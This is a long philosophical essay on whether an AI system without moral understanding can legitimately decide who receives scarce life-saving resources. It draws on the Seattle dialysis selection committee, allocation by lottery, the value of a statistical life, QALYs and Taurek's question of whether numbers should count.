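# Can an AI system that does not understand what a life is legitimately decide who gets life-saving resources?

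## The question and the argument behind it

A life-and-death resource decision is a choice about who receives a scarce good when those who go without are more likely to die. Transplant services make such decisions about organs, and hospitals make them about intensive-care beds. Insurers make them when they choose which treatments to pay for, and governments make them when they set budgets for road or workplace safety. According to *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people reason about kidney allocation, computer systems already help match donors with patients and estimate what a transplant would do for each patient. OSV News' *Pope Leo encyclical on AI shows need for humanity in healthcare* discusses an encyclical in which Pope Leo raises the concern that AI-powered collection of health data could determine who receives care. The philosophical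 question is whether the decider must understand what a life is and why losing it matters, or whether correct calculation under proper authority is enough.

Suppose there is one kidney and two patients, both a good match for it. One is 34, has spent a year on dialysis, has two small children, and would probably gain twenty years from the transplant. The other is 61, has waited six years, lives alone, and would probably gain nine. Laboratory tests can provide some of the information needed to choose between them, and a statistical model can provide more. But someone also has to decide whether gaining twenty years should count for more than gaining nine, whether six years of waiting give the older man a claim, and whether the children should count at all, since counting them may treat a childless person's life as worth less. Participants in the kidney study were asked which features of a patient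 were relevant, which of two patients should get the kidney, and why. The dispute is over whether it matters if a decider picks the right patient without understanding why that choice is right or what the other patient stands to lose.

Those who think it would matter, and who think that AI systems lack the grasp, can argue like this:

1. Only a decider who understands the values at stake can legitimately make life-and-death resource decisions. (Call this the requirement premise.)
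2. AI systems do not, or cannot, understand those values. (Call this the incapacity premise.)
3. Therefore an AI system cannot legitimately make life-and-death resource decisions.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but how long it holds depends on whether step 2 is that AI systems *do not* understand what a life is or that they *cannot*. If they do not, the conclusion holds only until one of them does. It holds permanently if they cannot, but defending that claim requires an argument about every possible machine, and a list of current failures doesn't provide one.

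*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) contains an argument with the same structure about authority. If exercising authority requires a capacity for moral responsibility, and AI systems lack that capacity, then an AI system in a leadership role can act authoritatively but nobody acquires a duty to obey it. Similarly, a small girl who orders her older siblings about creates no duties in them, even if they play along. Catholic institutions have come close to asserting the whole argument about life and death. In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, two Vatican departments hold that only a human being is self-aware enough to follow the voice of conscience, in a passage that Catholic Review quotes. In October 2025 the Pontifical Academy for Life and FIAMC, an international federation of Catholic medical associations, issued a statement on medicine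 which held that AI may support a physician's judgement but that decisions about a patient's treatment must stay with a human being. The first position supports the second only if whoever decides must have a conscience, which is the requirement premise.

Anyone who rejects the requirement premise accepts that a decider with no idea why a death is bad could have the right to choose who risks dying. They must then base that right on something else, such as the patients' consent or a law passed by an elected parliament. They should also apply the same view to people, so that a bored official who follows the allocation rules correctly would be just as legitimate as a thoughtful one. Many people would accept that. A halfway position treats a decider's understanding as a pro tanto reason in its favour, which means a reason that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh. On that view, a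 machine's lack of understanding counts against letting it decide, but saving enough additional lives might outweigh that. The three-step argument then fails, because step 1 requires that only a decider with understanding can be legitimate.

Anyone who rejects the incapacity premise must hold that some AI system understands, or could understand, why a patient's death matters. They then owe an account of understanding and some evidence that the system fits it. A run of correct allocations will not be enough, since the disagreement is about whether understanding lies behind them. Even showing that a system understands would not establish that it can legitimately decide, because the requirement premise makes understanding necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. A philosopher with flawless moral understanding, for example, still has no right to reassign a donor kidney from one patient to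 another.

### Knowing that a life matters and understanding why

Moral understanding is, roughly, a grasp of why something is right or wrong that is good enough to explain it and to judge new cases. In *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, Croce (2019) treats the philosophers Alison Hills and Paulina Sliwa as the leading proponents of the two main views of it.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, defines it through abilities. Let *p* be a moral claim and *q* the reason why it is true. For the kidney case, *p* might be "it would be wrong to pass over the older man on the ground that nobody would miss him", and *q* might be "his life matters for what it is to him, whoever else depends on it". To understand why *p*, one must judge that *p* and that *q* is why, and in suitable circumstances one must be able to:

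- follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
- give that explanation in one's own words;
- get from *q* to *p*, or at least to the view that *p* is probable;
- get from a similar reason *q′* to a similar conclusion *p′*;
- supply *q* as the explanation when given *p*;
- supply *q′* when given *p′*.

The items about *p′* and *q′* are the hardest. Someone who properly understands the lonely man's case should be able to apply that understanding to a prisoner whom most people dislike.

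Croce gives the example of a scholar who tells a student that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. A similar case could arise in a hospital. A senior colleague tells a trainee transplant coordinator, who has good reason to trust him, that an older patient's life matters because it is the only one he has. She believes this, and it is true, so she knows that his life matters and can repeat the reason. The following week, she has one patient who will never regain consciousness and another who does not want the transplant. She cannot tell whether the same reason applies to either of them, because she knows that a life matters without understanding why.

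Hills would say that the trainee lacks a set of abilities which, like riding a bicycle, come with practice and cannot be learned from a description. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, would say that the trainee knows too little. On this view, moral understanding is having enough moral knowledge, and how much a person knows depends on which possibilities she can tell apart. The colleague can distinguish a life's value to the person living it from its value to dependants, and from whatever value remains when nobody is there to experience it. The trainee hears one sentence and cannot tell which of these it excludes. Croce objects that a hearer could take in every relevant reason and still fail to see how the reasons connect. Sliwa has a partial answer, which is that agreeing with a sentence takes little understanding. A hearer who lacks the concepts may learn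 only that the sentence is true, without learning which truth it expresses. That seems right, but "knowledge" then includes much of what Hills meant by "grasp", and the two views are closer about the trainee than they look.

Hills and Sliwa differ more over the general capacity for moral understanding. For Sliwa it is the ability to know right from wrong, meaning the ability to acquire moral knowledge when the relevant evidence is available. Perception, imagination, emotion and reasoning can all contribute. Sliwa credits deep moral understanding to Julie, who is kind and honest and reliably sees what a situation calls for, but can only shrug when asked why. Julie does not meet the conditions on Hills's list. Sliwa also holds that someone can be excellent at moral explanation and have very little moral understanding, like philosophers who reason well about equality but miss the gender inequality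 around them. This converse case matters as much for machines. A system that explained its choices well and applied the explanations to new cases would have much of what understanding takes on Hills's view, whereas on Sliwa's view its explanations would be evidence of understanding, possibly good evidence, but not part of it.

The gap narrows again for the allocation of scarce treatment. Sliwa thinks people can answer some questions only by careful reflection, including whether an American volunteer or the local doctor should get the sole dose of an untested Ebola drug. So even on the view that makes room for Julie, a decider who cannot reason about competing claims is badly placed to make this decision, although Sliwa allows that other sensitivities can sometimes compensate.

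Hills and Sliwa both assume that the object of moral understanding is why some moral claim is true. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, thinks this leaves something out. Dishaw imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raise its price. The manager can explain that this is wrong because he could never justify it to the people who will go without, but he doesn't treat the wrongness as a reason against doing it. Dishaw thinks he fails to understand how a consideration bears on what to do, which involves taking it to be important and being disposed to use it properly in deliberation. On this view, a person who sees every relevant consideration and gives each roughly its due can reach the wrong verdict in a hard case and still have understood a good deal, so an allocator's error rate is a poor measure of its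 understanding.

All this supports the requirement premise less than one might expect. Hills presents moral understanding as an ideal, part of what a virtuous person has and uses, and concedes that people with poor judgement may do better to find someone reliable and follow their advice. Hills borrows an example from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which a man committed to opposing sexism is bad at spotting it and ought to take women's word for it. Deciding about the kidney without moral understanding may therefore fall short of an ideal, but showing that the decider had no right to decide requires a separate argument.

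### Four meanings of "understand what a life is"

The phrase in the question is vaguer than the philosophers' definitions, and people use it for at least four different things.

Understanding what a life is can mean knowing biological facts, such as what keeps an organism alive, what kidney failure does to it, and how long a particular patient is likely to survive. It can also mean using the word "life" correctly, by applying it to the right things and drawing the right inferences from sentences that contain it. Sceptics say that even in these senses, language models understand less than they appear to. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* reports their view that a system that produces moral statements neither understands nor endorses them, and only makes statistical predictions from patterns in its training text.

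Understanding what a life is can also mean grasping its value to the person living it. The older man has plans, people he remembers, and a preference for mornings. His death would end all of that for him, and a decider who understood this would see why his death is a loss even if nobody else noticed it.

The remaining meaning is felt acquaintance with loss. In *A Hanging*, Orwell describes walking behind a condemned prisoner in Burma who stepped aside to avoid a puddle on the way to the gallows. Orwell already knew that the prisoner was about to die, but he writes that until then "I had never realized what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man." Sliwa uses the passage as a case of moral understanding that comes from something like perception rather than a chain of reasoning. *Idealization in Moral Understanding* says that on Sliwa's view even a gut feeling of wrongness can be an instance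 of moral understanding. But Sliwa also cautions that testimony and imagination can teach a person much of what experience does, and that some experiences leave people numb or cynical, and so less able to notice what others need.

The argument is sound only if "understand" has the same meaning in both premises, which is hard to achieve. On the biological reading, the incapacity premise is weak because a system can hold the facts about kidney failure and use them well, and few people would think those facts were all a decider needed. On the word-use reading, the incapacity premise is open to dispute, and it is unclear why knowing how to use a word should confer a right to decide. The incapacity premise has its best chance if understanding means felt acquaintance, at least if machines have no experiences, which is a question for the study of consciousness. But the requirement premise then becomes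 very demanding. A young doctor who has never lost anyone would fail the requirement, yet few people think she has no standing to allocate a bed. The requirement premise is most plausible on the remaining reading, where understanding a life means understanding its value to the person living it, and whether the incapacity premise is true on that reading is an open question. The argument is best defended on this reading, provided that examples about grief or mortality don't change the meaning of "understand" in the second premise alone.

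### What legitimacy is

Legitimacy is the standing that entitles a decision-maker to decide. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) describe it as a relation between those who hold power through an automated system and the people they hold it over, and they complain that writers on such systems keep confusing it with other virtues. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they separate three questions about power: who exercises it, how, and for what ends. Legitimacy concerns who exercises power, while accuracy, fairness, efficiency and, mostly, expertise concern how it is exercised.

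Their example is a friend who is bad with money. You invest well, care about her, and would manage her finances better than she does, but none of this gives you the right to manage them. In the same way, a system might predict survival after transplant without error and treat similar patients alike, but that would still leave open why anyone may use it to choose between two patients.

Social scientists often follow Max Weber and call an institution legitimate when people believe that it is. Stone and Mittelstadt call this descriptive legitimacy, and they point out that the belief can be false, as it was when the public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen before the facts came out. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which many people found it unsettling that a self-driving car's software might put a value on human lives. Such findings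 help predict whether people will tolerate a system, but neither public unease nor enthusiasm shows whether it has the right to decide.

These distinctions cause some trouble for the requirement premise. Understanding seems to be a kind of expertise, which affects how well somebody decides, and the example of the friend's finances suggests that no amount of it produces a right to decide. A defender can reply that the premise only makes understanding necessary. Stone and Mittelstadt leave room for this reply because they accept that a failure in the "how" or the "what" can take legitimacy away, as when an official with real authority uses it in a way that its terms forbid. The defender still has to explain why a lack of understanding takes legitimacy away when slowness or a mediocre error rate does not. Stone and Mittelstadt also note that an exercise of illegitimate power can be permissible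 all things considered. The apartheid state in South Africa had no right to rule, but it was still right that somebody enforced its law against murder. So even if the three-step argument succeeds, a hospital in an emergency might be justified in letting a machine choose.

On their account, the parties who need legitimacy are people and organisations, namely the hospital that uses a system and the firm that designs it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from the purpose of accountability. If we hold agents to account to maintain or improve society, then we should hold only humans to account, and treating a machine as accountable undermines the institution by obscuring who is responsible. This argument supports something like step 3 without mentioning understanding, so it would still be available if both premises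 were false. Theories differ on what would make an allocating body legitimate, whether consent, shared public reasons or a democratic mandate.

### Advising, applying a rule, weighing values

"The AI decided" can describe three different arrangements. In the first, the system advises the transplant team. It estimates that the younger patient would probably gain twenty years and the older one nine, and the team chooses. In the second, the system applies a fixed rule. Someone has already decided how many points each expected year of life and each year of waiting are worth, and the system adds them up. In the third, nobody has fixed the weights, and the system itself works out how much six years of waiting should count against eleven extra years of life.

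The requirement premise applies most clearly to the system that weighs values. When a system follows a fixed rule, the people who wrote the rule did the weighing, so a defender of the premise can say that their understanding is what counts. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* relies on a similar distinction between an AI that checks whether conduct complies with moral rules and one that makes the moral decision, and reports that people are wary of AI mainly when it makes the decision.

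These distinctions are less firm in practice than on paper. An adviser whom everyone always obeys is in effect the decider, and the Pontifical Academy for Life and FIAMC warn physicians against being mesmerised by the technology's results. Fixed rules also leave gaps that whoever builds the system has to fill. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of software that predicts reoffending, where somebody must choose how many people to detain wrongly to avoid releasing one who will offend again. Reasonable people disagree about that trade-off, and often an outside contractor with no public mandate makes it. A transplant formula requires similar choices, such as what to assume when a patient's records are incomplete. So it matters who weighs the values at each point. A group of people with two patient files, one kidney and no written criteria is also weighing values for itself, so the requirement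 premise applies to them in full.

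## The Seattle dialysis committee

In the summer of 1961, seven people in Seattle began choosing which patients with kidney failure would get dialysis and which would die. They read the patients' files and had few criteria except those they made up themselves.

Until 1960, permanent kidney failure was always fatal. Dialysis machines existed, but each connection destroyed an artery and a vein, so doctors reserved them for people whose kidneys were likely to recover after a few sessions. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010) describes how Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, solved this problem with a U-shaped tube that stayed in the patient's arm and could be connected to the machine repeatedly. Clyde Shields, a dying machinist, received the first one in March 1960 and lived another eleven years. When the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January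 1962, it had three machines and room for about nine patients.

Scribner (2002) recalls two committees. Physicians on the first decided who was medically and psychiatrically suitable, and seven anonymous people on the second chose among those who passed. The county medical society appointed the seven, who were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. According to Rothman, a historian of medicine, some physicians thought that questions like this one went beyond a doctor's expertise and that society should help answer them. They also wanted protection. Alexander (1962), the Life magazine article that made the committee famous, reports that colleagues were begging Scribner's team to take more patients than it could treat.

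### What the members weighed

The doctors promised the committee that it would never have to make a medical decision. They advised it to reject children, and also anyone over 45, because older patients tended to develop other serious illnesses. Their reasons for rejecting children were mostly medical, but they also thought it would be a mistake to accept a child if that meant rejecting a parent with a family to support. So the medical advice already included a judgment about whose death would do more harm. The doctors gave no other guidelines, and one of them later said, "We really dumped it on them."

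The members decided to stay anonymous and not to learn the patients' names. They accepted only residents of Washington state, reasoning that state taxes had helped pay for the research. This rule excluded their first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state. Then they listed what they would consider: age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance and future potential, and the names of possible references.

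Alexander's article reconstructs a meeting at which the committee had five candidates for two places. The members pieced the dialogue together from memory, so it is better evidence of the kinds of reasons they gave than of their exact words. One candidate, a mother of two from Walla Walla, would have had to move to Seattle, which her husband could not afford. The housewife on the committee said that if they wanted the greatest service to society, they should look at the chemist and the accountant, who had the best education. The banker replied, in Sanford's retelling, that both men were well off and had provided for their families, so their deaths would not burden anyone. The state official thought this would penalise people for being prudent.

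The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church, and took this as a sign of moral strength. The lawyer said that faith would also help the man endure a lingering death. The labour leader said that a widow with three children could remarry more easily than a very young one with six. After an hour and a half, the committee chose the aircraft worker, who had six children, and the churchgoing businessman, who had three.

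Alexander joked that a sensible candidate would father many children, throw away all his money, and fall ill when few other men were dying of the same disease. The joke was fair, because the committee had never settled whether it should choose the patient with the most to contribute or the one whose death would leave the largest burden. The chemist had much to contribute, but his death would have left a relatively small burden.

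### Why understanding was not enough

The committee members almost certainly knew what a life is. The minister dealt with death constantly in his work, and the surgeon faced life-or-death choices almost every day. When the surgeon heard that a patient they had passed over had died, he felt deep regret and a "dreadful doubt" about whether they had chosen the right man. If understanding were enough for legitimacy, the committee would have been entitled to decide who got dialysis.

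Two members suspected that the committee had no right to make these decisions. The minister told Alexander that he felt forced into decisions he had no right to make, although the correct choice had seemed clear to him in each case. The banker did not really think he had the right to choose one patient over another, and he coped by telling himself that he was picking experimental subjects. These doubts don't prove that the committee lacked legitimacy, since people can be wrong about their own authority. But the minister's case illustrates the difference between judging well and being entitled to judge, because he was confident in his choices and still doubted his right to make them.

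In a 1967 law review article quoted by Sanford, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier argued that the committee was measuring people by a "middle-class suburban value system" and that creative nonconformists would lose out. They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys." Thoreau never married, lived alone in a cabin for two years and went to jail for refusing to pay a tax, so he would have looked like a poor candidate. An essay in The New York Review of Books also criticizes the committee's highly conventional standards and says that members preferred married men with children to unmarried men.

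Sanders and Dukeminier also conceded that broad discretion was perhaps justified while dialysis was still an experiment, but held that once it became an established treatment, justice required a transparent and fair way of choosing. On that view, the same seven people might have been entitled to choose in 1962 but not in 1967, with no change in how well they understood the value of a life. That understanding would then not be sufficient to entitle them to choose, and their standing would depend on something else, such as whether the people affected could know the criteria and object to them.

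Someone who thinks understanding is sufficient could reply that the members did not really have it, since anyone who grasped what a man's life was worth to him would not ask how active he was in church. This reply has some force, particularly on Dishaw's view, where understanding includes giving a consideration its proper weight in deliberation. Apart from age, almost nothing on the committee's list concerned what a patient's life was worth to the patient. But adding it would not have helped much, because all five candidates stood to lose everything, which gave each of them a claim but did not rank the claims. Knowing what a life is did not give the members the further standard they needed to pick two, so they fell back on what they admired.

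They also knew very little about the candidates. Their information came from each patient's own physician, and some physicians wrote better than others. The housewife wished she could meet the candidates, because it was hard to judge from a sheet of paper whether someone would hold on. The state official said the committee had been making life-or-death decisions on a "virtually intuitive basis" and wanted to hire investigators. Better information might have made the choices more accurate, but it would not have resolved Sanders and Dukeminier's objection to comparing people's social worth, at least case by case and without fixed criteria.

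The trouble was not that most of the committee's members were laymen. *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, calls the committee an unsatisfactory experiment, but it also describes the views of Stanley Shaldon, an early dialysis doctor at the Royal Free Hospital in London. Shaldon thought the patients best suited to long-term treatment had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and sufficient income. A doctor could present these as medical criteria, since dialysis was gruelling and a settled home helped, but they would still favour much the same people.

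### Comparing patients or drawing lots

At their first meeting, the Seattle members seriously discussed drawing straws. The surgeon was almost ready to vote for it, though he called it a way of making things easy on themselves. Philosophers soon took up both options.

Nicholas Rescher defended comparing candidates in 1969. He proposed five criteria: the likelihood that treatment would succeed, the patient's life expectancy, their role in a family, their potential future contribution to society, and their record of past service. Queensborough Community College's *Chapter 16*, a set of teaching notes, lists these criteria and adds that if too many candidates remained, Rescher would choose among them by chance. He justified the social criteria by arguing that society invests a scarce resource in whoever gets the treatment, so it may look for a return, and that it also owes something to people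 who have already served it. His method is more orderly than the Seattle committee's because the criteria are public and apply to everyone. Somebody still has to decide how much six children count against a chemistry degree, and Rescher did not claim that there was one correct set of weights.

James Childress replied in 1970 that once doctors have identified the medically suitable patients, the choice among them should be left to chance. He argued that comparing patients' contributions reduces them to their social roles, whereas a lottery gives each an equal opportunity and so respects a dignity that doesn't depend on usefulness. He added that patients could trust their doctors more if nobody was judging the worth of their lives, and that losing a draw is easier to bear than being told that you are worth less than someone else. He allowed rare exceptions for people the community could not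 do without in an emergency. His proposal would have given each of Seattle's five candidates a 40 per cent chance of one of the two places, though the woman from Walla Walla would also have needed money to move.

Sanders and Dukeminier found some legal support for lotteries in old murder trials of people who had killed others in overcrowded lifeboats so that the rest could live. American courts and commentators suggested that drawing lots might have been fair. English courts rejected the idea and held that all should die or be rescued together. Sanders and Dukeminier did not claim to know the best method, but thought any of the alternatives they considered was better than ad hoc judgements of social worth.

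Mavrodes (1984), in *Choice and Chance in the Allocation of Medical Resources*, objects that the case for random selection assumes that there are no morally relevant differences among the candidates. That would be a hard assumption to defend, since many people think it matters that six children may lose their father. But someone who favours a lottery can accept that such differences exist and still deny that anyone should have the power to rank people by them, which is their real disagreement with Rescher. A weighted lottery, which gives people with stronger claims a larger chance, would not resolve this disagreement, because whoever sets the chances still has to compare the candidates.

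At least one hospital, the Los Angeles County–USC Medical Center, did draw lots. *Patients selected for dialysis*, an extract from a 1969 article in the Columbia Law Review, reports that a lay advisory committee had recommended the practice. In a typical week, six to ten patients urgently needed dialysis and had shown, mainly by keeping appointments, that they could cooperate with treatment. Staff drew names from a hat until the programme was full, and patients who were not chosen stayed in for later draws. The hospital excluded alcoholics and criminals beforehand, so it still judged character to some extent. One doctor found it a great strain to turn away deserving patients while treating others whom he thought he was saving for an unhappy or antisocial life. He could send an especially deserving patient to a hospital that considered social worth.

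Drawing names from a hat can be a way of treating people as equals. The philosopher Stephen Darwall uses the term "recognition respect" for what is owed to any person as a person, whatever their merits. A hospital can show this respect through a lottery, even though the device that picks the winner understands nothing and cannot respect anyone. This is a problem for the view that whatever selects between two dying patients must understand what they stand to lose.

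The draw does not refute the requirement premise, because picking names from a hat involves no weighing of claims. As with a fixed rule, people did the weighing beforehand, when the advisers who recommended the draw decided that no difference among the remaining patients should count. The committee's decisions cannot settle whether understanding is necessary either, since all seven members had that understanding. Testing this would require a decider that weighed the patients' claims for itself without understanding them.

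### Why the method keeps changing

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt wanted to know "how the world decides that suffering shall come to some people and not ..." a line quoted in *The Frontiersmen* (1981), a law journal review. They separated the decision about how much of a scarce good to provide from the decision about who gets it, and argued that a society facing either one cannot honour all of its values at once.

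Each way of choosing visibly sacrifices some value. A market saves those who can pay. A politically accountable body has to explain publicly why some people will lose, and a lottery ignores differences that many people care about. Under custom, nobody has to give a reason until somebody asks for one. According to the 1978 Kirkus review of *Tragic Choices*, the book finds all four methods untenable and turns to mixtures of them, which tend to move in cycles. People adopt a method, others attack it for the value it neglects, and then the reform that follows is attacked too. The reviewer rightly complains that this account offers no theory for resolving the conflict, but it fits dialysis well as an explanation of why no method lasts.

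From the start, the Seattle programme combined fixed rules about age and residence, a committee that worked rather like a jury, and a price for treatment. Sanford describes a 1965 NBC documentary, *Who Shall Live?*, which reported that patients had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. The town of Shelton held pancake breakfasts and bake sales to raise the $30,000 for a young milkman, Buddy Franklin, and the centre admitted him. A Second World War veteran refused his neighbours' charity and withdrew his application. The committee's anonymity had kept its reasons out of public view, but once *Life* magazine printed them, people could see which values it was sacrificing.

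The argument over social worth has come back since. In 2009 a subcommittee of the Centers for Disease Control, the American public health agency, drafted guidance on who should get ventilators in an influenza pandemic. The draft cited the Seattle controversy and rejected any judgement of a person's overall worth to society, but it called priority for essential health workers "highly controversial" without ruling it out. During the Covid-19 pandemic, *What if some patients are more "important" than others?* reopened the question and suggested that digital technology could overcome an old obstacle, the time it takes to assemble a large committee. The cycle would continue if patients were chosen by formulas like those that now allocate organs, or if machines took over the burden of choosing.

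More funding ended the selection of dialysis patients in the United States. Seattle's committee stopped choosing patients in 1971, when state funds, private insurance and donations could cover every medically eligible patient whom doctors referred. The next year, a national law extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, to most people with permanent kidney failure, whatever their age, if they or their parents had the necessary work history. The law was partly the result of a bargain. Senator Russell Long had also wanted Medicare to pay for outpatient prescriptions. When the House negotiators refused, Long told their chairman, "you didn't give me drugs, you gotta give me the kidneys." President Nixon signed the law on 30 October.

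Dialysis is still rationed in some other countries. More than a third of the kidney specialists who took part in *Bedside rationing and moral distress in nephrologists in sub-Saharan Africa* reported having to choose among patients for dialysis. *Disparities in dialysis allocation* examines how, between 2008 and 2012, a Cape Town hospital committee chose patients for a programme with about 150 places. The committee based its decisions partly on a social worker's assessment of each patient's circumstances.

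After the 1972 law, the United States had to decide how much to spend on saving kidney patients rather than which ones to save. Medicare's kidney programme grew from about 16,000 patients and $229 million in 1974 to 437,000 patients and $23.9 billion in 2007, when it spent roughly $55,000 a patient. Congress did not add general cover for outpatient prescriptions to Medicare until 2003, and no committee had to review the individual cases of people who went without it.

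## Pricing the risk of death in safety regulation

A safety regulator rarely knows whose life it is deciding about. When a transport department puts barriers along a motorway, they save some drivers' lives, but nobody can say which drivers, and the drivers never find out. Economists use the term "statistical life" for one death that a measure is expected to prevent across a group when nobody can say whose. Unlike the Seattle committee, which could read files and argue about church attendance, a regulator has probabilities and costs, which it usually compares.

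### What the ten million dollars pays for

Suppose that cleaner air would cut the risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000 for each of a city's 100,000 residents, and that each of them would pay $100 for it. Together they would pay $10 million, and the expected number of deaths would fall by one, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. A measure that achieved this reduction for $6 million would pass the cost-benefit test, and one that cost $15 million would fail.

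None of the residents has agreed to die for $10 million, and most would refuse any sum. *Valuing Life*, which explains the method, notes that certain death differs in kind from a small risk, since society disapproves of suicide but accepts a driver who buys a compact car when a larger one would be safer. Dividing $100 by 1 in 100,000 only puts the prices of different risks on a common scale, much as shops quote saffron by the kilogram although hardly anyone buys a kilogram.

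The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term "value of statistical life" in 1968. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, explains that Schelling thought the worth of human life was too "awesome" a question for economists, so he asked what it was worth to make death less likely, and to whom. He answered that it should be worth whatever the people who might die would pay, since "where life and death are concerned we are all consumers."

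On this account, the official who does the sum need not understand what a life is. The residents understand what they stand to lose, and their $100 already reflects it, so the official is applying a fixed rule. But someone must still judge which figure to use. A rich resident might pay $300 for the same reduction in risk and a poor one $20, so if officials used each district's own figure, they would clean the air in rich districts first. Using one average for everybody avoids this, and the reason for doing so is a view about equality that doesn't come from what residents are willing to pay.

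Banzhaf traces the idea to a failure twenty years before Schelling's essay. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that it funded, to design a first strike. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers. They recommended overwhelming the Soviet defences with large numbers of cheap propeller planes, many of them decoys. Many crews would have died, but the analysts had given those deaths a weight of zero because they saw no way to quantify them. The Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious.

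This is a clear case of a calculation that went wrong because it left out what a life is. The commanders also wanted turbojets and had found other mistakes, so their anger was not purely moral. Still, they noticed an omission that the computation could not have revealed. RAND's economists then proposed to repair the omission with another number. Jack Hirshleifer argued that if training a replacement cost $10,000, but the Air Force would sacrifice up to $15,000 of equipment to save the man, the calculation should value his life at $15,000.

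Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot who wrote his dissertation under Schelling, looked for that limit. He estimated that the Air Force, by fitting an escape capsule to the B-58 bomber, had valued a pilot's life at a minimum of between $1.17 million and $9 million, depending on the assumptions. He also looked at pilots who accepted extra danger for about $2,280 more a year, but he did not divide that pay by the added risk, which would have given between $491,000 and $983,000 per life. Banzhaf's explanation is that a pilot choosing a job faces only a risk, whereas a commander choosing equipment for a whole force can expect actual deaths.

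Schelling's method prices the commander's decision by the pilot's choice, and critics have objected to that step. John Broome, an economist who later turned to philosophy, argued in 1978 that not knowing who will die should make no difference to how bad the death is. If the city knew that a particular woman would die, no amount of compensation would be enough for her, so the project passes the test only because nobody knows who will die. But each resident does face only a small risk when the city decides, and people accept such risks every day to save money or time. This reply works well where the people who bear the risk also get the savings, but badly for a family living beside a factory whose customers live somewhere else.

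The economist Trudy Ann Cameron proposes replacing the term "value of a statistical life" with "willingness to swap" money for "microrisks", because the public takes "value" to mean intrinsic worth and "life" to mean an actual life. The new term would prevent some misunderstandings, but it would not help the family by the factory.

### Counting years and their quality

If regulators use a single value for every statistical life, preventing the death of an 85-year-old counts as much as preventing the death of a 20-year-old. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution in the United States, gave older people a lower value because they had fewer years left. Opponents called this the "senior death discount", members of Congress took up their complaint, and the agency backed down.

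Health economists often count years of life and adjust them for health. A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a score for the person's health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. If a treatment raises a patient's score from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years, it produces 10 × 0.3 = 3 QALYs. If the treatment costs $90,000, each QALY costs $30,000, and a health service can compare that with the cost of a QALY from hip replacements or cancer drugs.

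The objection from disabled patients concerns treatments that save lives. For example, two women might have the same infection when there is only one course of the drug that cures it. Either would live ten more years with the drug and die without it. One is otherwise healthy, so treating her yields 10 QALYs. The other uses a wheelchair and has a quality-of-life score of 0.7, so treating her yields 7. The calculation gives the first woman priority, although the second would also lose the rest of her life. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because a person who has already had the bad luck to be disabled then gets lower priority for life-saving treatment.

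Part of the problem is that the scores often come from surveys of the general public, who tend to rate life with a disability lower than disabled people rate their own lives. But better surveys would not remove the objection. If curing paralysis is a benefit that a health service should pay for, then life with paralysis has to score lower than life without it, and the QALY uses that same score to value keeping a paralysed person alive.

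One solution is to count every added year as a full year for everybody, and to use the health scores only for treatments that improve health. Both women would then score 10. But a drug that added a year of constant pain would count as much as one that added a good year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the scores are for, which can't be determined from the scores themselves. Using a formula to rank patients for organs by expected survival involves a similar choice about which differences between patients should count.

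### Whether losses to different people add up

Both the statistical life and the QALY depend on adding up benefits to different people. Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that this is a mistake. He imagines owning a supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it, and five other people need a fifth each. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would flip a coin to give each person an even chance. He would do the same if it were fifty people against one.

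His argument starts with the claim that the five deaths would be worse than David's. David could reasonably ask, "Worse for whom?" They would be worse for each of the five, but David's death would be worse for David. None of the five loses more because the other four also die, so nobody suffers a loss five times as great.

Taurek contrasts this with a fire that threatens six objects of equal value, where he would save five rather than one because five are worth five times as much to him. He would also care if an arm broke off Michelangelo's *Pietà*, though the statue would not miss it, but a man's arm matters to him only because the man will miss it. So in Taurek's view, people who add up lives treat them as valuable objects. The requirement premise was most plausible where understanding a life meant understanding its value to the person living it. If Taurek is right, anyone who reasons from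 totals lacks that understanding.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that people who add up suffering think fifty headaches might together be as bad as a migraine, not that they are the same thing as one. A person could sensibly decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, and Parfit saw no reason why "more suffering" should lose its meaning when the headaches are spread across fifty people.

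Taurek could answer that she has all of her headaches herself and can compare them with a migraine, while no one person has all the headaches of fifty strangers. That is true, but it does not show that the fifty headaches together are no worse than one stranger's headache. To show that, Taurek needs the further moral claim that harm to one person is just as bad as equal harm to each of any number of people. Parfit could think of no one besides Taurek and C. S. Lewis who believed this.

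Taurek also argues that David could keep the drug if it were his, so anyone else who owned it should be free to give it to him. Parfit answers that David's permission is agent-relative, which means that it allows him to put himself first but does not extend to a bystander. Perhaps a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but a third person who could save either one without losing anything should save the life. Taurek denies even this to stay consistent, which makes his position hard to accept.

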